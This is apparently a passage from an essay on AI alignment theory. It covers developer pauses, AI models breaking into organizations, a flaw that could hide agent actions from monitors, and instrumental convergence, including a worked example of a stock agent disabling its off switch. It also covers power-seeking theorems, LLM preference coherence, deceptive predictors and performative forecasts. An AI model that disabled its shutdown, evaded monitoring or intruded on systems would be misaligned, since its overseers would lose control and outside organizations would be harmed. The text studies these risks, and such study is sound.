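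Developers may also start to lose more progress when they pause. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said its September pause had a "real competitive cost". UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI help has made the models of OpenAI's rival Anthropic improve nearly twice as fast. If that is right, a six-week delay now loses almost as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have without that help.

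The year's record on noticing break-ins is worse. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in which AI models broke into outside organizations. Google's Gemini got into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability, and Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. The public waited four months to find out, though Google may have known much earlier. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 past test runs and learned that its Claude models had broken into three organizations. In both cases, the break-ins were long finished by the time anyone outside the developer could have asked for a pause.

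METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, as one would expect from Shimi's argument about inscrutability.

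### Agreeing to slow down

If one company pauses, its rivals can carry on, so its pause is hardly a test of coordination. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The statement describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and says the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier together.

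Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A few days later, Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that each company could in theory have slowed down at any time. They named competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles to slowing down together.

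On 30 November, Anthropic, acting alone, postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused general releases of new advanced models, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. This is somewhat better evidence for interruptibility than OpenAI's pauses, since by his account Anthropic wasn't reacting to a particular escape. But the delay came four months after the company disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organizations. It is also partial, since smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei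 calls the company's measures experiments and not permanent commitments.

One of those measures shows how competition can weaken a safety rule. Amodei recommends that the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. UNN attributes the difference to investors and the race with other companies. Anthropic might reply that a rule binding every developer can be stricter than one binding only itself, but it would then be conceding Shimi's point about coordination. The blogger thezvi goes further in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic gives its rivals a reason to race by racing towards superintelligence itself to set a good example.

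Amodei wants binding law because a single company that ignores voluntary rules could endanger everyone. So far the companies have the White House accord, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones that officials and six companies agreed to on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. These steps could shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, but none requires a company to stop when it finds one. The standards are due eight months after Gemini's break-ins, at the end of the month in which Anthropic plans to start training its next model.

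## A single agent acting on its own

Shimi's UAO leaves open what is putting pressure on the world. Much theoretical work on alignment assumes that it is an agent, which observes the world, forms beliefs about it and takes the action it expects to turn out best. Decision theory gives such an agent this rule:

choose the action a with the highest value of Σ P(o | a, e) × U(o)

Here e is what the agent has observed, and P(o | a, e) is the probability it gives to outcome o if it takes action a. U is its utility function. The sum runs over all possible outcomes and gives the action's expected utility.

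Suppose the boiler shop's stock agent follows this rule and has to order either 30 valves or 10 for the winter. In a cold winter the large order earns £900 and the small one £300. In a mild winter the large order loses £200 and the small one earns £250. If the agent gives a cold winter a probability of 0.6, the large order is worth 0.6 × 900 − 0.4 × 200 = £460 on average and the small one £280, so it orders 30. If a new forecast lowers the probability to 0.2, the averages become £20 and £260, and the agent orders 10 because its beliefs have changed, though its goal is still profit.

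Someone who knows an agent's beliefs and goals can predict what it will do without knowing how it works inside. A theorist thinking about a takeoff is in much the same position as a weak chess player who can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win. Economists had also already proved many theorems about the rule of maximizing expected utility. The rule resembles the aim of reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers train a system to get the highest expected reward. If most advanced systems end up following the rule, results about it should apply across designs.

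### When one agent settles the outcome

The stock agent doesn't act unilaterally, because it needs a supplier to fill its orders and an owner to pay for them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes what an agent would need to do without others: a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology and other strengths sufficient to dominate the world completely. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

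A world government could be a singleton without any AI. An agent could also have a decisive advantage and not use it. Bostrom discusses the years after the Second World War, when the United States alone had nuclear weapons but didn't use them to take over the world. He thinks an AI might hesitate less. Most people wouldn't stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI's utility function might value each further unit of resources as much as the last.

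Other people's reactions are part of P(o | a, e). As long as those reactions matter, knowing one agent's goal isn't enough to predict the outcome. Once the agent has a decisive advantage, they hardly matter, and its goal nearly determines the outcome. The single agent is therefore a much better object of study for someone who expects foom than for someone who, like Robin Hanson, expects that no project will pull far ahead. If Hanson is right, the single agent may fail the test of cause, as the pricing agent did in the boiler shop.

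### Money pumps

The usual reason to expect an advanced AI system to follow the rule is that a system whose preferences don't fit a utility function can be made to take losses for no gain.

Suppose a purchasing agent prefers copper pipe to plastic, plastic to steel, and steel to copper. It has a copper pipe and £100, and will pay £1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. A trader offers steel for the copper, then plastic for the steel, then copper for the plastic. The agent accepts each time and ends up with its original copper pipe and £97. After 33 rounds of these three trades, it has the same pipe and £1.

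No utility function fits these preferences, since copper would need a higher number than plastic, plastic a higher number than steel, and steel a higher number than copper. Preferences without such cycles are transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences over gambles are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions, the agent ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function.

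The money pump is a good argument against cyclic preferences but a weaker one for completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank copper against plastic, and adding £5 to the copper doesn't help it decide. It might swap copper and £5 for plastic, then plastic for copper alone, which leaves it £5 poorer. But it can avoid this by refusing any option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Elliott Thornley makes this argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Adam Bales, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), also concludes that a system can avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximized expected utility.

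### Why different goals can lead to the same plans

An agent that does follow the rule may be dangerous even if its goal sounds harmless. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and stop others from changing their utility functions. This tendency is now called instrumental convergence, because the agents converge on the same means, or instruments.

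Suppose the stock agent's only goal is to keep the shelves full until spring, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It estimates a 0.9 chance of success if it runs all winter, a 0.3 chance if someone switches it off, and a 0.1 chance that someone will. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Disabling the switch would raise this to 0.9. The agent will therefore disable it, even though its utility function doesn't mention survival, unless doing so has other effects that lower its expected utility by more than 0.06.

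Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, a robot can either switch itself off or go through a door and finish in any of three rooms. If these four end states have different rewards, assigned at random, being off has the highest reward a quarter of the time. The best policy is to go through the door the other three-quarters of the time. With 99 rooms, going through the door is best 99 per cent of the time.

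The theorems extend this kind of count to Markov decision processes, in which the agent always sees the full state of its world and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. If the environment has the right symmetries, the best policy for most shuffles keeps more options open, which often means staying switched on.

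The theorems are about perfectly optimal policies, and developers don't choose reward functions at random. If training reliably gives the highest reward for switching off when asked, the optimal policy switches off, whatever most other reward functions would favour. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality and find that retargetability is enough to produce the tendency to seek power, even in decision-makers far from optimal. Their result covers more realistic systems, but it still describes what happens across many possible targets, and a developer needs to know about the one that training produced.

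### What coherence leaves open

Flint's worry about invented functions applies here too. As Rohin Shah pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. The purchasing agent does too, if we suppose that it enjoys paying £3 each time it goes round in a circle. So if we know only that a system is coherent, and put no limit on what its utility function may depend on, we can't infer whether it will resist being switched off.

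Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) discusses the obvious fix of defining utility over states of the world instead of histories. Coherence then rules out some behaviour, but it also rules out ordinary preferences that depend on how a result came about, such as wanting to win a game without cheating.

One reply is that people will build advanced AI to get results. As Jeremy Gillen argued about superhuman helpers, a system that has to get past unfamiliar obstacles must choose actions for where they lead. This is reasonable, but the argument now relies on the premise about results instead of on coherence. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who is himself very worried about future AI, similarly objects that the argument that a superintelligence will behave like a utility maximizer begs the question. It assumes "pure-consequentialist"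 preferences, which depend only on the state of the world after the agent has acted. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend also cares about how they act along the way, and may use all their intelligence to do it well.

Byrnes expects a superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences, since ambitious projects need them, but thinks it could have other kinds too. He responds to the argument that pure consequentialists would outcompete mixed agents by saying that a mixed agent could still be capable enough to take control and keep rivals from appearing. This response depends on there being a singleton. If many AI systems go on competing for decades, the argument from competition is much stronger. He takes more seriously the argument that training selects for whatever earns the most reward and so may favour systems that pursue reward by any means.

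### Agents inside the world they model

The expected-utility rule treats the agent as if it stood outside the world, like someone playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes four problems that appear once the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

The first concerns the choice itself. To compare two actions, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one. But an embedded agent might be able to read its own code and work out which action it will take, and then it isn't clear what "if I took the other one" means. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent can take $5 or $10. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, so it takes the $5. The statement about the $10 is then true, but only because any "if" statement with a false condition is true in logic. An agent that trusts such proofs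 can end up taking the smaller sum. In the formula, P(o | a, e) is undefined for any action that the agent is certain it won't take.

The second problem is the agent's model of the world. The agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete description of the world, especially since that would include the agent and the description itself. It also can't work out everything that follows from what it already knows.

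The third problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation, is how an agent could trust a more capable successor, or its own later self, to pursue the same goal. The fourth, subsystem alignment, is that an agent's parts may work against each other, as the boiler shop's two agents do if we treat the shop as one system.

People can still use the expected-utility rule as an approximation despite these problems, as economists routinely do for firms and households. The problems matter more when someone wants a guarantee, and the approximation is worst when an agent is changing itself, as it may well be during a takeoff.

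### Telling agents from other systems

All of this is useful only if we can tell which systems are agents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a thing as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict what it does, which he called the intentional stance. The stance helps us predict a chess program's moves but not a falling stone's path, which we can already predict from physics.

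What a system does can still mislead us about whether it is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) mentions a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but only by accident, and it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper's test for agency is whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

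They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The mouse passes the test if it switches to choosing left.

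A further experiment shows what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm and prove that it recovers the right diagram of decisions and goals. The proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change they learn about, and that the experimenter can make all the changes the algorithm needs. Nobody could run all of these experiments on an AI system already acting in the world economy.

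A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designer together pass, because the designer would have built it differently if told about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by RL, whose policy no longer adapts once training has ended. A language model is harder to classify, because it may well change its advice without retraining if someone tells it in plain English that the heater has been rewired.

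Agency can also be a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It is the amount by which the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a given goal predicts its actions better than chance. For a single decision among n actions, the formula comes to:

MEG = the highest average, over all β, of log p(action) − log(1/n)

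where p(action) is proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). The number β says how reliably the system picks better actions. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best one. The formula uses whichever β fits the behaviour best, so a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed.

Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average natural logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because they are equally predictable from where the cheese is.

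This measure can avoid the problem of Shah's twitching robot, because the analyst must specify which variables the goal may depend on and can leave out the system's own actions. If those actions are included, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't reveal much. A system can also score close to zero because the analyst didn't think to include what it was pursuing. But one of their theorems is encouraging for anyone looking for long-term goals. If all of an agent's influence on next week passes through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards tomorrow as towards next week.

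### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have preferences that fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, swapping the order to cancel out any habit of picking the first. Then they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and fitted these to the answers with the formula:

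P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability.

In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the pipe example. A model that chose at random in each comparison would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

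Later studies partly agree. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied what models choose when they act, and also found that more capable models have more coherent preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models are coherent about the economic content of a choice, but that irrelevant features of the menu sometimes affect what they choose. It also points out that when a language model must answer with a single token (one unit of text, such as a letter), its choices exactly follow the formula of a standard economic model of choice, with the network's raw scores as utilities. This is close to Shah's point, because any language model answering this way has a "utility" for each option on a given menu. The more interesting question is whether those utilities stay the same when the menu changes.

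Findings about models' time preferences conflict. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounts future money along much the same curve as people do, although their main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) probed the Qwen3 models more finely and found no stable time preference. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a given person would pay for various items, and the answers didn't fit any single utility function. But because the models were judging someone else's preferences, this is only indirect evidence about their own goals.

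For alignment, it matters more whether a model acts on these preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the work won a competition. Each of the 8,400 pairs of prompts set the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

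The models could have done better work, because urging them to try hard produced the version the judges preferred 76.8 per cent of the time. The models also took some account of consequences. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the judges preferred their work to work with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. So a model can rank outcomes very consistently without working towards the ones it ranks highest, at least in writing tasks like these.

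### Do they pursue the goals people give them?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities on a task someone has set them. Their measure is:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score at full ability − random score)

One task was to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five blocks, using a measuring tool that gives noisy readings. The researchers separately tested how well each model could estimate a block's height, then simulated the tower it would build if it measured that carefully. Suppose random choices give 15 cm, careful measuring would give 17 cm and the model builds 16.5 cm. The model gains 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

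Most of the eight models scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements than they did when measuring was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a newer agent still performed well when a task was changed but stayed equally hard, though irrelevant objects resembling goals could distract it.

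Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail. They split a model's error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance. Here are three invented systems that should each set a room to 20 degrees:

| Four attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
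| 23, 23, 23, 23 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 20, 24, 20, 24 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 17, 23, 17, 23 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The top system behaves as if it had the wrong goal, and the bottom one as if it had no stable goal.

The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, covering science, programming and safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This held even between long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent usually can't average actions it has already taken.

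Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Two things weaken this conclusion. First, error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 25 to 67 per cent. Second, the tasks had clear right answers, so the training goal was roughly the intended one. The researchers themselves worry that if developers specify the goal badly, that mistake would come to dominate the error as models improve.

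### Byrnes's brain-like learner

Byrnes would expect language models to fit the agent description poorly, but he doesn't find that reassuring about later systems. In his view, a language model gets most of its competence from pretraining, where it learns to predict human text and so to produce it. If it does something clever, the main reason is that a person might have written the same thing.

He illustrates this by guessing that a model's chance of producing a correct, difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining and 30 per cent after all the RL that follows. In Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, pretraining supplies about 156 bits and the later stages about 8. On these numbers, pretraining accounts for 95 per cent of the total, which is a little below the 99 per cent that Byrnes suggests but supports the same conclusion.

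According to Byrnes, people learn differently because they copy others only when they want to. Most people have an inborn wish to fit in, so seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream can change how much they want to join him. Someone with no social drives would learn only that queuing gets ice cream, and would join him only if they already wanted some. Byrnes expects a future "brain-like" AI to see people as such a person would, and to get all its wants from a reward function that programmers write. Unless the programmers find a way to write kindness into that function, he expects the AI to treat people as one more mechanism to exploit. Such an AI would fit the expected-utility rule much better than a language model does, and most of the classic arguments about agents would apply to it.

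Nobody has built this system, and Byrnes says it depends on ideas nobody has had yet. But his argument leads to a prediction about present systems. Developers increasingly use RL that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks with checkable answers, and he thinks this selects for success by any means, including cheating. Researchers could give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of this training and test whether copies with more of it work harder for the outcomes they rank highest. If even the copies with a great deal of RL don't, his account of where agency comes from would look weaker.

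A brain-like learner would also be hard to keep track of. Byrnes expects it to keep learning while it works, so a system with good intentions today may see its options differently and want other things in six months. Omohundro's agent would try to prevent this, because a later self with different goals would serve its current goals badly. But to succeed, the agent would itself have to solve robust delegation, the problem of ensuring that a successor pursues the goals it was meant to pursue.

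## A model of the world that predicts but does not act

The expected-utility rule multiplies a prediction, P(o | a, e), by a utility, U(o). A world model in the strict sense keeps the prediction and drops the utility:

P(o | e, a) = the probability of outcome o, given evidence e, if someone takes action a

If the owner of the boiler shop asks such a model about her winter order, it might give 10 valves a 0.95 chance of selling out and 30 valves a 0.6 chance. The model has no measure of how good selling out would be, so nothing in it favours either order. The main questions for people who rely on such a model are whether it is accurate and what happens when they use its answers, rather than what it wants.

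Many researchers use the term "world model" more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among the systems called world models. It also lists models that predict observations and actions together, which are already close to agents.

The action in the formula has to be something people do, not something they only observe. Suppose the shop has always placed big orders when the forecast was cold. In its records big orders go with cold winters, so a model that only extends the records will treat an order of 30 valves as evidence of cold weather. Ordering valves doesn't change the weather, so a model that advises on decisions has to represent what causes what.

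### Conditioning a predictive model

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) starts from existing kinds of language models. It supposes that a pretrained model predicts what certain "cameras" will show. A language model's camera is the whole process that turns events into training text, in which people write things, websites publish them, and developers collect and filter the result. To predict the text well, the model needs some representation of the world that produced it.

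A user steers the predictor by conditioning it, which means supplying some text and asking what would come next if that text had really appeared. In effect, the model infers which states of the world would best explain the text, then predicts the continuation from them. Hubinger and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5. When they supplied only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction promising a full solution.

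The second answer may be no better than the first, because a user can condition only on what the camera would show, and a report that only claims to solve a problem looks much like one that does. Paul Christiano and others had earlier illustrated this with a diamond in a vault. A model that predicts the security camera's picture gives the same forecast whether the diamond stays put or a thief takes it and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens.

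Hubinger and colleagues worry more about who the predicted author is. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will publish a full solution within a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a deceptive AI already exists and would fake whatever document users are likely to ask for. If the user conditions on a solution appearing, the odds are ten to one that the AI wrote it, and the predictor will write what it predicts such an AI would write. If the user instead asks for an ordinary paper that people had a 1 in 5 chance of producing, the chance that the AI wrote it falls to about 0.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but GPT-3.5 did end one sample article by stating that "an AI writer" had written it.

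A user could reduce the risk by conditioning on events that make powerful AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroyed the world's chip factories or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survived. But a deceptive AI that already exists could fake the evidence for any of these events, so the user can't push the risk below the probability the predictor assigns to such an AI existing now. Hubinger and colleagues think careful conditioning could at best produce work that some conceivable group of people could do. They also think asking about the future is circular, because the predictions are safe to read only if the future was likely to be safe anyway.

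### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to train a new kind of system whose job is to explain data. Their Scientist AI has two parts. The first, which they call the world model, proposes theories about causes and gives each one a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × P(data | theory)

Short theories that fit the data get the most weight. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns P(Y | X), averaged over the theories according to their weights. Exact averaging would take too much computation, so a neural network approximates it.

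Averaging the theories' estimates can make the system more cautious. Suppose a theory with weight 0.9 gives an action a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and a rival theory with weight 0.1 gives it a 30 per cent chance. Under the first theory alone, the action would fall within a limit of 1 per cent, but the average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.09 per cent, which is over the limit.

The design also separates "someone wrote X" from "X is true". A seller's claim that a valve lasts twenty years can have several causes, including the valve's quality and the seller's wish to sell it. A language model learns how often people write such claims, whereas a Scientist AI would have to estimate how often they are right.

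Bengio and colleagues think that an AI agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, affordances (the range of things it can do) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI leaves out goal-directedness and limits affordances to reporting probabilities. It keeps no memory between questions, and each question should have exactly one correct answer, so that the system cannot choose an answer for the effects it would have.

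Scientist AI's main safety use is as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm, and a filter blocks the action if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) adds that a safe system would also need independent checks and operational controls.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) contains Bengio's formal case that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that lets harm through the guardrail. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and the training never directly rewards this. The proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among the networks that training could start from, and a sceptic will want evidence for that.

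LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, has not yet produced much evidence. In July 2026 it announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential for training and evaluating core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). For now, the case for Scientist AI seems to rest mostly on arguments about its design.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

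David Dalrymple and colleagues use a world model to check an AI system that may itself be an agent. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) they define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce:

1. A world model describes how the system's surroundings respond to it.
2. A safety specification states the property that people want to hold.
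3. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that world model, perhaps with a stated probability.

For the boiler shop, the specification might require at least 30 kinds of heating part to be in stock all winter. The world model would cover customers, suppliers and prices. The verifier might then prove that the pricing agent has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the specification.

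If the world model leaves out the stock agent, the shelves would still empty even if that proof were flawless. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. If nobody knows whether a price rise will cut sales by 10 or 40 per cent, the model should allow for both. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification.

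A guarantee about a model becomes a weaker guarantee about the world:

chance of failure ≤ chance of failure in the model + chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters

If the second term is 5 per cent, the shop's proof supports a limit of 5.1 per cent, and a better verifier can lower that by at most 0.1 percentage points. Most of the work is in building the world model, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". Dalrymple set up the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, to develop tools for this approach. A power grid is a more promising place to start than a town full of customers, because the grid's equations are known.

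### Predictions that change what they predict

All three designs produce answers that someone will read. Suppose a website announces a probability p that the town will run out of boiler valves this winter. Households buy spares when the number is high, so the true probability becomes:

q = 0.1 + 0.8p

If the website announces that the probability of a shortage is 0, the true probability is 0.1. If it announces 0.1, the true probability is 0.18. An announced probability p is accurate only if p = 0.1 + 0.8p, which gives p = 0.5. The only accurate forecast therefore makes a shortage five times as likely as the false forecast of 0 does.

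A forecaster that aims for a good score may not choose the accurate forecast at all. One common way to score forecasts is by squared error, where lower is better. If forecasts don't affect events, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Here they do affect events:

| Announced probability | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
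| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The accurate announcement has the worst score. The forecaster does best by announcing 0 or 1, and the score gives it no reason to prefer the one that avoids a shortage. With the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the effect is milder, and the best announcements are about 0.04 and 0.96.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate when forecasts influence events. For yes-or-no questions, a suitable scoring rule can bring that forecast as close to accurate as desired, but no scoring rule can do this when there are three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already identified a simple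 class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events.

Even a perfectly honest forecaster may have to choose between several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Given how they assume readers respond, publishing a probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would make that the actual probability of a run. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which forecast the AI should print, even though the choice affects how likely a run is.

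A model must detect its influence before it can exploit it. Training on a fixed historical record doesn't teach it to do this, because its outputs can't change the record. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such training doesn't penalize taking influence into account either, so nobody knows what the model will do once its outputs can affect what it predicts. Regular retraining can also lead to self-fulfilling forecasts without any model aiming for them. If the website announces 0.1 one winter and then uses each winter's true probability as its next forecast, it will announce 0.18, then 0.244, and drift towards 0.5.

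Both Hubinger's and Bengio's groups consider asking the model what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Households that hear nothing might behave as if the website had announced 0, so the answer would be 0.1. This removes the incentive to manipulate, but the forecast becomes wrong once people read it. The method suits a guardrail better than a published forecast, because a guardrail needs a prediction of what would happen if an action went ahead, and only a filter has to see that prediction.

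### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent already has a world model, though so far the world model has looked like an alternative to the agent.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other and always has at least two actions, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. People can give it goals of up to n steps, including either-or goals. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent is rational or has any particular architecture.

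Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices are enough to estimate P with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.2 and goals have up to 51 steps (n = 51), the error is at most about 0.11. With up to 201 steps, it is at most 0.056. An agent that can pursue goals with more steps must therefore have learned a more accurate model.

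To extract the model, an observer offers the agent a series of choices between incompatible goals. For example, the observer could tell the boiler shop's stock agent to press a green button and then get at most k of its next 100 orders delivered on time, or to press a red button and get more than k delivered on time. A competent agent presses whichever button gives it the better chance. If it presses red for every k up to 69 and green from 70 upwards, the observer can infer that the supplier delivers about 70 per cent of orders on time, without looking inside the agent or asking it for a forecast.

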